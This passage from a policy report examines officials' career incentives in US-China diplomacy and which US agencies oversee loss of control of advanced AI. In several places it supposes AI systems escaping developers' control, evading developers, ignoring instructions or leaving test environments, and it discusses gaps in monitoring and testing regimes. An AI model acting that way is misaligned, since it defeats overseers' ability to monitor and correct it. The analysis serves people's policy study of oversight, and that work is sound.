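Whether that concern reaches government depends on whom the government hires. The appointees the Bulletin describes are mostly executives and investors who want the military to adopt AI faster, and the administration removed one director of its AI testing center over ties to Anthropic. An engineer who worries about loss of control could reasonably conclude that experience at an AI company helps get a government post only if the administration approves of the company.

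## Career incentives of Chinese diplomats

Chinese diplomats answer to the leadership of the Communist Party, and since China abolished presidential term limits they have had little hope of outlasting Xi Jinping. An American official who falls out with one administration can wait for the next or take a job in industry. The careers of Chinese diplomats can therefore help test whether officials still fear looking soft when no voter, senator or independent newspaper can punish them.

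### Suspicion of foreign ties

After Mao Zedong took power in 1949, his premier Zhou Enlai built a diplomatic corps almost from scratch out of graduates, former soldiers and peasant revolutionaries. Many Chinese associated diplomacy with the concessions that earlier governments had made to foreign powers, so the new diplomats had to avoid looking weak. Martin (2021) writes in *China's Wolfpack*, an excerpt from his book *China's Civilian Army*, that Zhou told them to behave like "the People's Liberation Army in civilian clothing". They had to meet foreigners in pairs, so that each could report on the other, and ask permission even for trivial things. They could not date or marry foreigners. Martin writes that these rules are still in force.

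The worst time to have foreign ties was the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976, when junior diplomats locked ambassadors in cellars and beat them. Its effects may have lasted. In Goldkorn's *Peter Martin on what makes China’s diplomats tick — and so ticked off*, a podcast transcript, Martin tells the story of Ke Hua, the ambassador in London when Margaret Thatcher came to power. Ke told Beijing frankly that Britain was not about to have a communist revolution. He also wanted to send a cable on the advantages of democracy, but gave up because nobody else in the embassy would sign it.

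### Promotion and discipline

Chinese law requires diplomats to have professional knowledge and language skills, as well as loyalty and good "political quality". In *Who Are China's Diplomats?*, Scobell, Li and McFarland (2026) describe the foreign ministry as the diplomatic arm of the party rather than of the state. They also find that each generation of career diplomats has been better educated than the last, so the party evidently wants competence as well as obedience.

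Between 1949 and 2023, 1,357 Chinese diplomats held posts at or above the rank of ambassador or assistant minister, and about 13 percent of them rose to vice-minister. Up to 2014, spending more of a senior career abroad was associated with worse prospects, with 48 percent lower odds of promotion for an increase of one standard deviation in the share of foreign postings. A simpler explanation than suspicion of people with foreign ties is that diplomats in Beijing get to know more of the senior colleagues who can help them. The penalty for time abroad was no larger in periods of political turmoil, when suspicion should have been strongest.

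From 1982 to 2014, Chinese diplomats whose posts had involved them in more international disputes were more likely to become vice-ministers, while experience negotiating treaties brought no clear advantage. The Communist Party may have been rewarding toughness, although settling a dispute can take tact, and disputes that ended in China's favor gave diplomats no clear advantage.

Few senior Chinese diplomats lose their posts for disciplinary reasons. Outside the years 1963–1976, only six cases are documented up to 2023, and since the late 1970s the usual stated reason has been corruption. But Martin thinks diplomats are afraid. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which treats political disloyalty as corruption, has punished more than 1.5 million officials across the government. Diplomats have had to criticize themselves in front of colleagues and undergo loyalty inspections. The small number of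 removals is consistent with Martin's view, since frightened people avoid giving cause for punishment.

### The rise of the wolf warriors

"Wolf-warrior" diplomacy, named after a series of patriotic Chinese action films, means answering foreign criticism with public insults, sarcasm and accusations. *Have China's Wolf Warriors Gone Extinct?* (Jost 2024) dates its rise to 2019. That July, Zhao Lijian, a Chinese diplomat in Pakistan, quarreled on Twitter with Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser. China's ambassador to Sweden told a radio station that "we treat our friends with fine wine, but for our enemies we have shotguns". The Swedish foreign ministry summoned him more than 40 times in two years.

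Most Chinese ambassadors seldom or never used the "wolf warrior" style, according to The Diplomat's *China's Wolf Warriors Aren't the Majority of the Pack* (2022). The few frequent users served mainly in countries on bad terms with the United States, such as Iran and Venezuela. Scobell and colleagues regard the style as an old party tactic rather than a trait of a new generation. If diplomats could protect their careers only by sounding tough, many more would have done so.

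Four explanations compete:

- **Signals from Xi.** Xi has long called on diplomats to be more assertive. But Dai and Luqiu (2022), in *Wolf Warriors and Diplomacy in the New Era*, point out that he also promotes a "shared future for mankind", so diplomats could find support for either tone.
- **Nationalists at home.** China Media Project's *Growling Back at the West* (2021) describes supportive comments on a report about Zhao by the state news agency Xinhua. Comments on an official account are weak evidence of public opinion, but a diplomat might still value them.
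- **Personal ambition.** The profile *The Man Behind China’s Aggressive New Voice* describes Zhao as almost alone at first, attacking critics on Twitter while his colleagues put out bland statements. Martin thinks he was "working towards" what he believed Xi wanted, faster than his superiors were.
- **Foreign criticism.** Other governments were condemning China over Xinjiang, Hong Kong and later the pandemic, and foreign reporters were asking aggressive questions.

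All four explanations could apply to the same person, since an ambitious diplomat would have paid attention to Xi and the nationalists and had plenty of foreign criticism to answer. It is easier to determine when the tone changed and who changed it than to separate these explanations.

### Evidence from press conferences and tweets

Dai and Luqiu analyzed 20 years of transcripts from the foreign ministry's press conferences and found that the language grew more hostile under Xi, but only on specific issues. In *Unpacking China's Wolf Warrior Diplomacy*, Lim, Ito and Zhang (2025) scored the positive and negative words in each of 34,607 exchanges with reporters between 1997 and 2023. The tone toward developing countries hardly changed. The tone toward OECD members, most of them rich democracies, turned sharply negative in July 2019, worsened early in 2020 and eased slightly from September 2022.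 It had been similarly harsh around 2000, after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Lim and colleagues think the party's intervention in the ministry was probably the main cause. In January 2019 Qi Yu, a personnel official with no foreign affairs experience, became the ministry's party secretary. Party inspectors arrived that September, and in January 2020 they faulted the ministry for failing to carry out Xi's ideas on diplomacy. The second drop in tone followed almost immediately.

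This sequence would make sense if diplomats feared the leadership. But the first drop came before the inspectors arrived, during the protests in Hong Kong, and the second came as the pandemic began. Words about Hong Kong and the pandemic are among the best markers of harsh answers, so foreign criticism may explain much of the timing. Lim and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause, but they found that all the spokespersons sounded much alike. This suggests that the ambition of a few individuals is not the explanation, at least for press conferences, where diplomats had less freedom than on Twitter.

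On May 31, 2021, Xi signaled that those diplomats should soften their tone when he told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, that China should present a "trustworthy, lovable and respectable" image. Brazys, Dukalskis and Müller (2022), in *Leader of the Pack?*, collected more than 200,000 English-language tweets from that year by diplomats, embassies and state media. They labeled 1,000 of them by hand and used these to build a scale from friendly to combative. Xi's remarks had reached every group of diplomats, so the researchers had no unexposed group to use as a baseline. They instead compared accounts in OECD countries, which are the usual targets of abuse, with all the others.

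Tweets from OECD countries became friendlier relative to the rest, but only by 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations. Brazys and colleagues illustrate how small this difference is with two real tweets. One says that studying the origin of Covid-19 calls for collaboration, "not blame". The slightly friendlier one says that more countries are approving Chinese vaccines.

Such a small response could mean that diplomats feared sounding too soft more than sounding too harsh, or that they correctly judged that Xi did not want a much softer tone. The official summary of the meeting also mentioned a "public opinion struggle", and the best-known wolf warriors kept tweeting and being promoted.

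The harsh messages did little to improve China's reputation. Mattingly and Sundquist's *When does public diplomacy work?* (2022) tested real tweets by Chinese diplomats on 4,677 people in India. Some saw five friendly tweets, others five hostile tweets about the United States, and the rest tweets about entertainment. The friendly tweets improved most views of China by about a tenth of a standard deviation, even just after Chinese and Indian troops fought a deadly border battle in June 2020. The hostile tweets had no effect before the battle. Afterward, they worsened opinions of the Chinese people and improved opinions of Americans, although this analysis was exploratory. Waseda University's *Impact of China's "Wolf Warrior Diplomacy" on Public Opinion in East Asia* (2026) reports that such messages also made China less popular in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

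Mattingly and Sundquist suggest that diplomats send these messages because of political pressure at home. That is plausible, but a tweet that fails to win over the foreign public can still serve a purpose abroad. Jost describes the main aim as disarming foreign critics. A foreign government might keep quiet about Xinjiang to avoid a public fight, even if the tweets made its citizens think less of China.

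All these studies measure only what diplomats say in public. Their secret cables to Beijing would be a better test of whether fear distorts their advice, because an ambassador could insult a host government on Twitter while privately recommending a compromise with it.

### Who rose and who fell

Zhao became a foreign ministry spokesman soon after his quarrel with Rice. Martin thinks the quarrel won him the job, since he had not been on track for it. In 2020 Zhao suggested that the US Army might have brought the coronavirus to China. In January 2023 the ministry made him a deputy director of the department for border and maritime affairs. He had already been a deputy director in the information department, so he lost visibility more than rank. The ministry may have wanted a quieter spokesman, but the tone of its press conferences had begun to soften four months earlier, so his departure did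 not start the change.

Other combative diplomats did well. As ambassador to Canada, Lu Shaye accused Canadians of "white supremacy", and he caused further controversy as ambassador to France. Xi then chose him as special representative to Europe, a post that Respublica says gives him wide scope on matters from Ukraine to tariffs. Hua Chunying, a spokesperson during the harshest years, became a vice-minister in 2024.

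Cui Tiankai is the best counterexample. As ambassador in Washington, he distanced himself from Zhao's attack on Rice, tacitly apologized to her and later publicly disagreed with Zhao's tactics. He stayed in the post until 2021. So a senior diplomat could look softer than a colleague the party was promoting and still keep one of the most important jobs in the service.

Qin Gang succeeded Cui, then became foreign minister at the end of 2022. He had earlier planned Xi's foreign trips as head of protocol, and European diplomats found him curt in private. He disappeared from public view in June 2023, was removed as foreign minister a month later and left the party's Central Committee in July 2024. The government has never publicly explained why. Nothing in his record suggests that he was unusually soft, and his colleagues may have learned only that being close to Xi would not protect them.

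Liu Jianchao's case is also unclear. He joined the foreign ministry in 1986, later helped the party's discipline inspectors pursue fugitives abroad, and then ran the party department that deals with foreign political parties. His prospects attracted attention after the upheaval of 2023. Caixin's *62岁中联部原部长刘建超被开除党籍* (2026) reported on October 30 that the party had expelled him. When the party expels an official, it usually lists breaches of discipline but seldom explains why investigators chose that person, so his expulsion is not evidence that the party punishes softness.

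The careers of Zhao and Lu show rewards for toughness more clearly than any of these cases shows punishment for softness. The rewards may also depend on what the leader wants at the time. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, party leaders wanted to end sanctions and later to host the Olympics, and Chinese diplomats became very good at charming foreigners. Like the students in Tetlock's experiment, they adapted to whoever would judge them.

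### Whether officials can now raise the danger of AI

Party approval could therefore quickly make a subject safe to discuss. In November 2026 Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Xi also discussed AI with President Trump that month.

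An official who repeats the essay's warning is now unlikely to look like a crank. Applying the warning to a particular Chinese company's model is riskier, because the company may have powerful supporters. Proposing limits on Chinese AI as part of a deal with the United States would be riskiest, since it could look like giving in to a rival.

In the earlier model, escaping blame for a disaster was worth only 0.09 to the official, while the burden of acting was 0.5. If the essay reduced that burden to 0.05, an official would take an ordinary precaution. But if Chinese officials face the same penalties for softness as the invented American official, a precaution that looked soft would still carry an extra penalty of 2.7, and the official would not take it.

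If officials went further than the essay, for instance by naming a dangerous Chinese model or delaying its release, and then won promotion, that would be better evidence of change than officials quoting the essay. Quoting it would show little, because Chinese diplomats have also handed out books of Xi's thought at receptions. Another sign would be party inspectors faulting ministries for neglecting the risk, as they faulted the foreign ministry over Xi's ideas on diplomacy. Officials continuing to raise the danger after relations with Washington worsened would be especially strong evidence, because doing so would no longer help China's diplomacy.

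### How two bureaucracies could reinforce each other

Suppose officials in both countries recommend firmness whenever the chance that the other country is hostile exceeds 10 percent, and each government thinks that chance is 30 percent. Both sets of officials recommend firmness. Each government then sees the other acting firmly and has to decide what that means.

Suppose each government believes that a hostile government would always act firmly and a harmless one only half the time. Each time it sees the other act firmly, its estimate of the chance that the other is hostile rises, from 30 to 46 percent after one round and to 63 percent after two. By then, even officials who faced equal blame for being too firm or too soft would recommend firmness, and this can happen even if neither government was hostile at the start.

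The estimates rise this much only because each government overlooks the career incentives of the other's officials. If a government knew that officials afraid of looking soft would make a harmless rival act firmly 96 percent of the time, two rounds would raise its estimate only to 32 percent. The fundamental attribution error would make governments more likely to overlook these incentives.

When American and Chinese diplomats met in Alaska in March 2021, the Americans listed their criticisms of Chinese policy, and the Chinese accused them of encouraging other countries to attack China. In data that Brazys and colleagues collected, Chinese diplomats' tweets became markedly more combative at that time. This episode alone cannot show whether the exchange made either side more suspicious, or whether officials on either side were protecting their careers.

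The same process would make joint precautions against runaway AI harder to propose. As the estimate of hostility rises from 30 to 63 percent, the extra penalty for looking soft roughly doubles, to about 5.7. Officials in Washington and Beijing could then privately favor the same limits on AI, with neither side willing to suggest them first.

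## Officials who gained or lost by cooperating with rivals

Several American officials who proposed joint precautions with a rival went on to bigger jobs. Their careers disprove the simplest version of the argument, that looking soft always hurts an official, and give some idea of when cooperation is safe.

### Securing Soviet weapons

In the fall of 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with nuclear weapons in several of its republics. Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and his House counterpart, Les Aspin, proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defense budget on aid to the Soviets. They soon withdrew the plan because colleagues feared that voters would resent helping an old enemy during a recession.

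Nunn tried again with Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. The new bill was smaller, and its supporters presented it as protection for Americans rather than help for Russians. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, explained to a group of senators how warheads might go missing, and within weeks the Senate approved up to $400 million by 86 votes to 8.

Nunn was known as strong on defense, but he had voted against authorizing the Gulf War that January. The quick victory made his vote look like a mistake, and many people thought the vote had ended his chances of becoming president. His career seems to have suffered from that vote but not from his support for sending money to Moscow.

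William Perry, who had overseen the development of stealth aircraft at the Pentagon in the 1970s, became deputy defense secretary in 1993 and defense secretary a year later. The Senate approved him unanimously. He championed the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons, and repeatedly visited a Ukrainian missile base to watch its dismantling. Ashton Carter oversaw the program as an assistant secretary and was defense secretary from 2015 to 2017. The program clearly did not ruin either man's career, but it may have done little to help, since both were also weapons experts and good managers.

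By the Pentagon's count, the program helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all their Soviet warheads by the end of 1996. These totals somewhat overstate the program's effect, because deactivating a warhead can mean only taking it off its missile, and an arms treaty already required many of the cuts. Republican critics in the 1990s complained that American aid freed Russian money for new weapons. They restricted parts of the program, such as housing for former Soviet officers, but did not end it.

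### Collisions at sea

American and Soviet warships used to shadow each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967 Soviet ships scraped the destroyer USS Walker on two consecutive days. John Warner led the American side in talks on preventing such accidents and, as secretary of the Navy, signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks and set up yearly meetings between the two navies. Warner won a Senate seat in 1978, kept it for thirty years and chaired the Armed Services Committee.

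This is a weak test of whether officials fear looking soft, because agency interest alone would have made the Navy support the agreement. It protected the Navy's ships and crews, required no cuts in its forces and left naval officers in charge of carrying it out.

### New START

Rose Gottemoeller is a better test because she had made her career in arms control and had no reputation as a hawk. She was the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and restored the inspections that had stopped when an earlier treaty expired. President Obama wanted the treaty, military leaders testified in favor of it, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

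Obama then chose Gottemoeller as under secretary of state for arms control. Most Republican senators opposed her, and some accused the administration of keeping quiet about Russian violations of another treaty, but the Senate confirmed her in 2014. Two years later she became deputy secretary general of NATO. She owed these promotions to the president she had negotiated for and to allied governments that supported the treaty. Her career shows that an official can openly work for an agreement with a rival and rise, but not that the next president would have rewarded her for it.

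### The opening to China

For years after the dismissals of the 1950s, even discussing a friendlier policy toward China was risky. In 1954 the Pentagon forbade cadets to debate whether the United States should recognize the Communist government, and West Point forfeited a debate with Rutgers. President Eisenhower said he disagreed with the ban but did not lift it. Crean (2017) writes in *With Fear and Favor* that public figures who questioned the policy risked ostracism, and that the lucky ones were ignored.

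Roger Hilsman, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, broke this silence in a speech in December 1963. He said that Communist rule in China would last but proposed no change in policy, not even a relaxation of the travel ban. The press liked the speech, and nobody important condemned it. Hilsman left the government a few months later after clashes over Vietnam, so his departure is poor evidence that he suffered for what he said about China. In 1966 scholars went further, calling for a new policy at well-publicized Senate hearings.

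Crean argues that fear of China helped bring about this change. As long as Americans expected the Communist government to collapse, they could treat any contact with it as appeasement. Once they thought it would last, a powerful and completely hostile China looked more dangerous than one with some ties to the United States. Polls in the 1960s found that Americans considered China a greater threat to peace than the Soviet Union, even as support for lifting the bans on trade and travel grew. But no survey asked about both the threat and the bans, so Crean cannot show statistically that the people who feared China most were the ones who changed their minds.

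Officials who wanted a new China policy spoke of "containment without isolation". Turner (2008) writes in *Containment and Engagement* that they wanted to keep enough military power in Asia to deter China while gradually increasing contact with it. An official could thus recommend talking to a rival without claiming to trust it. In October 1967 the Johnson administration invited advice from John King Fairbank, the Harvard historian whom McCarran's subcommittee had once questioned. Fairbank complained that Washington had hardly treated relations with China as important.

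None of the main policies changed before Johnson left office. Turner attributes this partly to the war in Vietnam and the lingering politics of the "loss of China", but considers China's hostility the most important obstacle. Officials who advised waiting could therefore have been afraid of the political consequences, or correct that Mao was not interested.

In experiments, hawks have an advantage in making peace, and President Nixon had that advantage because he had made his name as an anticommunist. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, planned the opening to China in secret and kept most of the State Department out of it, so opponents had nothing to attack until Nixon announced in July 1971 that he would visit. Kissinger became secretary of state in 1973. Two aides who had joined his secret trip to Beijing, Winston Lord and John Holdridge, later became ambassadors.

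Nicholas Platt, a more junior diplomat who took part in Nixon's 1972 visit, had started learning Chinese in 1962, barely a decade after the State Department dismissed John Service. In his oral history, *Ambassador Nicholas Platt* (2018), he cites the example of Charles Bohlen, who had studied Russian before the United States had relations with Moscow and was ready when they became important. Platt spent four years in Hong Kong watching China and three as an analyst in Washington. After the visit he ran the political section of the American mission in Beijing, worked at the White House and the Pentagon, and was ambassador to Zambia, the Philippines and Pakistan.

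Platt also risked less than most diplomats. Bohlen had been his father's college roommate, and Platt's father-in-law, a Wall Street banker, had suggested finance if diplomacy did not work out. What happened to Service might have deterred a diplomat without such connections from studying Chinese.

Penalties can also come long after the cooperation. Chas Freeman, who interpreted for Nixon in Beijing, later became ambassador to Saudi Arabia. In 2009 he gave up an appointment to chair the National Intelligence Council after critics attacked his views on Israel and China. Freeman blamed supporters of Israel, so his views on China may have mattered little.

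### The arms-control staff after SALT

The clearest penalties came after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In May 1972 Nixon signed a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missile defenses and an interim agreement freezing the number of offensive missile launchers, which left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, thought the negotiators had conceded too much and got Congress to demand equal numbers in any later treaty.

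Over the next year the administration cut the budget of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and replaced many of its senior people. Gerard Smith, who had led both the agency and the American delegation, resigned. General Royal Allison, who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, lost his position under pressure from Jackson, even though he was a career Air Force officer carrying out his superiors' policy. His replacement, General Edward Rowny, was much more skeptical of arms control. Rowny retired in 1979 to protest the second SALT treaty, and President Reagan later put him in charge of negotiations with Moscow.

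Nixon and Kissinger had made many of the decisions Jackson disliked, some without telling the delegation. Nixon won reelection by a landslide that November. His and Kissinger's subordinates lost their posts, much as the research on blame avoidance would predict. But Nixon had long distrusted the agency's staff himself, so some might have had to leave even without Jackson.

### Lugar's defeat

Lugar lost the Republican primary for his Senate seat on May 8, 2012, to Richard Mourdock, Indiana's state treasurer, by about 61 percent to 39. Lugar had backed New START and worked with Obama on securing weapons, and his opponents called him Obama's favorite Republican.

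Lugar's critics had many complaints besides his support for New START. He was 80 and had not owned a home in Indiana since the 1970s, and a local election board had ruled that spring that he could not vote from his old address. Conservative groups spent heavily against him. In a statement after his defeat, Lugar listed votes that had been unpopular with his party, including those for the bank bailout, aid to carmakers, two of Obama's Supreme Court nominees and New START. In 2006, fifteen years after he helped create the Nunn-Lugar program, the Democrats had not run a candidate against him. The treaty probably hurt him mainly as one more sign that he cooperated with Obama.

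### Hawks who lost their posts

Hawkish officials can also lose their jobs. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, his commander in Korea, in April 1951. MacArthur wanted to extend the war to China, while Truman wanted to limit it and seek a ceasefire. MacArthur had publicly threatened China without permission and criticized Truman's policy in a letter that a Republican leader read in the House. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the dismissal.

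Truman removed MacArthur for publicly defying him, not for the far more damaging mistake of assuring him the previous October that China was unlikely to enter the war. MacArthur came home to cheering crowds and addressed Congress, and polls found that most Americans opposed his dismissal. He never held another command, but he became chairman of a large company. The State Department dismissed John Paton Davies three years after MacArthur's removal, and Davies had to start a furniture business.

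John Bolton lost his job as President Trump's national security adviser in September 2019. Trump said he had disagreed strongly with many of Bolton's suggestions, while Bolton said he had offered to resign. Trump had been more willing than Bolton to try talks with North Korea, Iran and the Taliban. This is the best example here of a hawk losing a post over hawkish advice, and it fits the earlier prediction that officials are punished for displeasing whoever judges them.

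In April 2025 Trump dismissed several members of the National Security Council staff, including David Feith, a China hawk who worked on technology. The activist Laura Loomer had just met Trump and questioned the loyalty of some of his staff, though Trump denied that she was responsible. The White House did not explain the dismissals. Feith's hawkishness toward China is an unlikely reason for his, because Trump was steeply raising tariffs on Chinese goods that month.

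MacArthur and Bolton both lost their posts after clashing with a president. Neither lost his post because a warning about a rival turned out to be exaggerated. Officials would have to fear blame for exaggerated warnings for blame to be equal.

### What the rewarded cases had in common

| Case | Hawkish reputation | President's support | Danger people could picture | Money of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
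| Nunn-Lugar | Nunn and Perry | Lukewarm at first, strong from 1993 | Stolen or stray warheads | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea | Navy leaders | Yes | Collisions | Little needed |
| New START | No | Yes | Russian warheads without inspections | No |
| Opening to China | Nixon | Yes | A hostile, nuclear-armed China | No |
| SALT | Nixon | Faded after the signing | Soviet missiles | No |

The president's support separates the rewarded officials from the punished ones better than anything else in the table. The SALT negotiators served a hawkish president and faced an obvious danger, but Nixon stopped protecting them once he had his agreement and wanted Jackson's cooperation. Gottemoeller had no hawkish reputation but did well because Obama kept backing her. Only Nunn-Lugar had a substantial budget of its own, which may be why it lasted two decades under presidents of both parties.

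The earlier model shows how these conditions could work together. The invented official lost 3.2 by taking a precaution that looked soft: 2.7 in expected blame for softness and 0.5 in ordinary burden. Suppose the president's support cuts the blame for misplaced softness from 9 to 1, and a dedicated budget cuts the burden to 0.1. The loss falls to 0.4. That is still more than the 0.09 the official gains by preventing a disaster that is hard to trace and has a 5 percent chance of happening during the official's tenure. If that chance is 30 percent, the gain rises to 0.54 and the precaution becomes worth taking. The loss would be 2.8 without the president's support and 0.8 without the budget, so on these numbers the official needs the support, the budget and the higher chance of disaster.

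These cases are famous and were chosen to test the argument, so they are not a representative sample. They can disprove the claim that cooperation always ends careers, but not establish how often it does. They also omit officials who thought of a joint precaution and kept quiet. A fairer test would compare the later promotions of everyone who served on American arms-control delegations with those of colleagues of the same rank who had worked on something else.

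### The 2026 talks on AI

The current talks between the United States and China are a test case, but nobody knows the outcome yet. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. Both lists say the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet again by November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list called it AI.

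Neither list commits anyone to limiting or testing a model. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two militaries also planned a memorandum on crisis communication, but they had not yet signed it, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

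Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most prominent American official in the talks. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 he said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

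Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military AI. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

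The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding concerns who decides on military action, so even if both governments honor it, an AI system could still escape its developers' control without any government ordering an attack.

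Bessent called the understanding one of the trip's main achievements, so he evidently expected credit for it rather than blame. But in the same interview he defended tighter chip restrictions and said American companies had to stay ahead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Like the 1960s officials who wanted containment without isolation, he combined cooperation with toughness. He also has the president's support, at least for talks.

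His staff may be more exposed, as the SALT negotiators were. Using the new channel could be the riskiest job. An American official who told Beijing that an American model had escaped control would give a rival embarrassing and perhaps useful information. Unless the governments agree on which incidents to report, that official could not cite a rule to defend the call.

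## Which US agency is responsible for loss of control of AI

None of the main federal documents on AI published in 2026 makes one agency responsible for preventing loss of control, or for dealing with it if it happens. Several agencies have duties related to part of the problem, mostly hacking. A small testing center in the Commerce Department comes closest to having the job, but it has little money and no permanent director. Some of the documents have classified annexes, which could assign the responsibility to an agency.

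Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for the worst scenarios: ability, inclination and opportunity. These conditions are useful for reading these documents because an agency could work on any of the three without anyone calling its work "loss of control".

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order is mostly about cybersecurity and requires a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other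 trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license.

The Treasury leads this work jointly with the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. It also leads a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the testing center, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that the order did not make clear who should do some of the technical work.

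The order does not mention loss of control. The hacking benchmark might still flag some of the models most likely to escape, since an AI system trying to evade its developers would probably need to break into other computers. But the benchmark measures a model's ability to hack, not its inclination to do so. It would therefore flag an excellent hacker that acts only on instruction but miss a mediocre one that often ignores its instructions.

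The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This works when a criminal directs the AI. But if an AI agent broke in against its user's wishes, prosecutors might not find anyone who intended the crime.

### The June memorandum on national security

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on how the military and the intelligence agencies should use AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), supports that reading, since it requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".

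But the memorandum also requires the AI systems agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and its definitions come close to addressing loss of control. A system is controllable if people can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary. It is steerable if people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues the objectives they give it, which is almost the opposite of misalignment. Agencies are also supposed to prioritize research on both qualities.

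These requirements cover only the systems that national security agencies use, so they would not apply to a model that escaped from a company's own data center before any agency had adopted it. The follow-up tasks are also narrower than the definitions. The Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk. The strategy's stated purpose is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems, the standard aims of information security. The three were also to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, which could include tests of controllability. The memorandum defines AI incidents in terms of degraded performance and lost data, so an agent that left its test environment and kept working normally would not clearly qualify, though officials could call it a technical malfunction.

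One clause might even remove a safeguard by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this in wartime, but a developer who discovered dangerous behavior in a deployed model would need the government's approval to fix it.

The order and the memorandum divide the work roughly as follows:

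| Agency | Main duties | Conditions they address |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Rates models' hacking ability; helps write tests for government systems | Ability |
| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | Opportunity, because repaired systems are harder to break into |
| CISA | Defends civilian government networks | Opportunity |
| Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Ensure that the AI they use is steerable and controllable | Inclination and opportunity, in their own systems |
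| Director of national intelligence | Gives priority to studying threatening foreign AI | Any of the three, but only in foreign models |
| NIST | Advises on voluntary access to models | None specifically |

Before the government adopts an American company's model, nobody in the table has to check whether the model is inclined to resist control. The memorandum's fifteen addressees did not include the Department of Commerce, which has the most experience testing such models.

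### What the Biden administration had assigned

The federal government once gave Commerce part of this job. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the department. The order's definition of those models included ones that might evade human control through deception. In October 2024, Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25, made the Commerce testing center the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The center was to check whether models could carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the development of other models that could.

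These duties were modest, since companies submitted models for testing voluntarily and the center could not stop a release. But if the tests had missed something, someone could have asked an official why. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 without giving the autonomy tests to another agency. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift since Biden from AI safety, such as encoding alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

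### The Commerce Department's testing center

The US AI Safety Institute opened at NIST after Biden's 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on evaluating foreign models. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

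Only the first name change is useful evidence of the center's purpose. The second followed Trump's September order for every agency to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). AI developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, so the new name makes the center sound as if it works on the most extreme dangers, though its duties did not expand to match.

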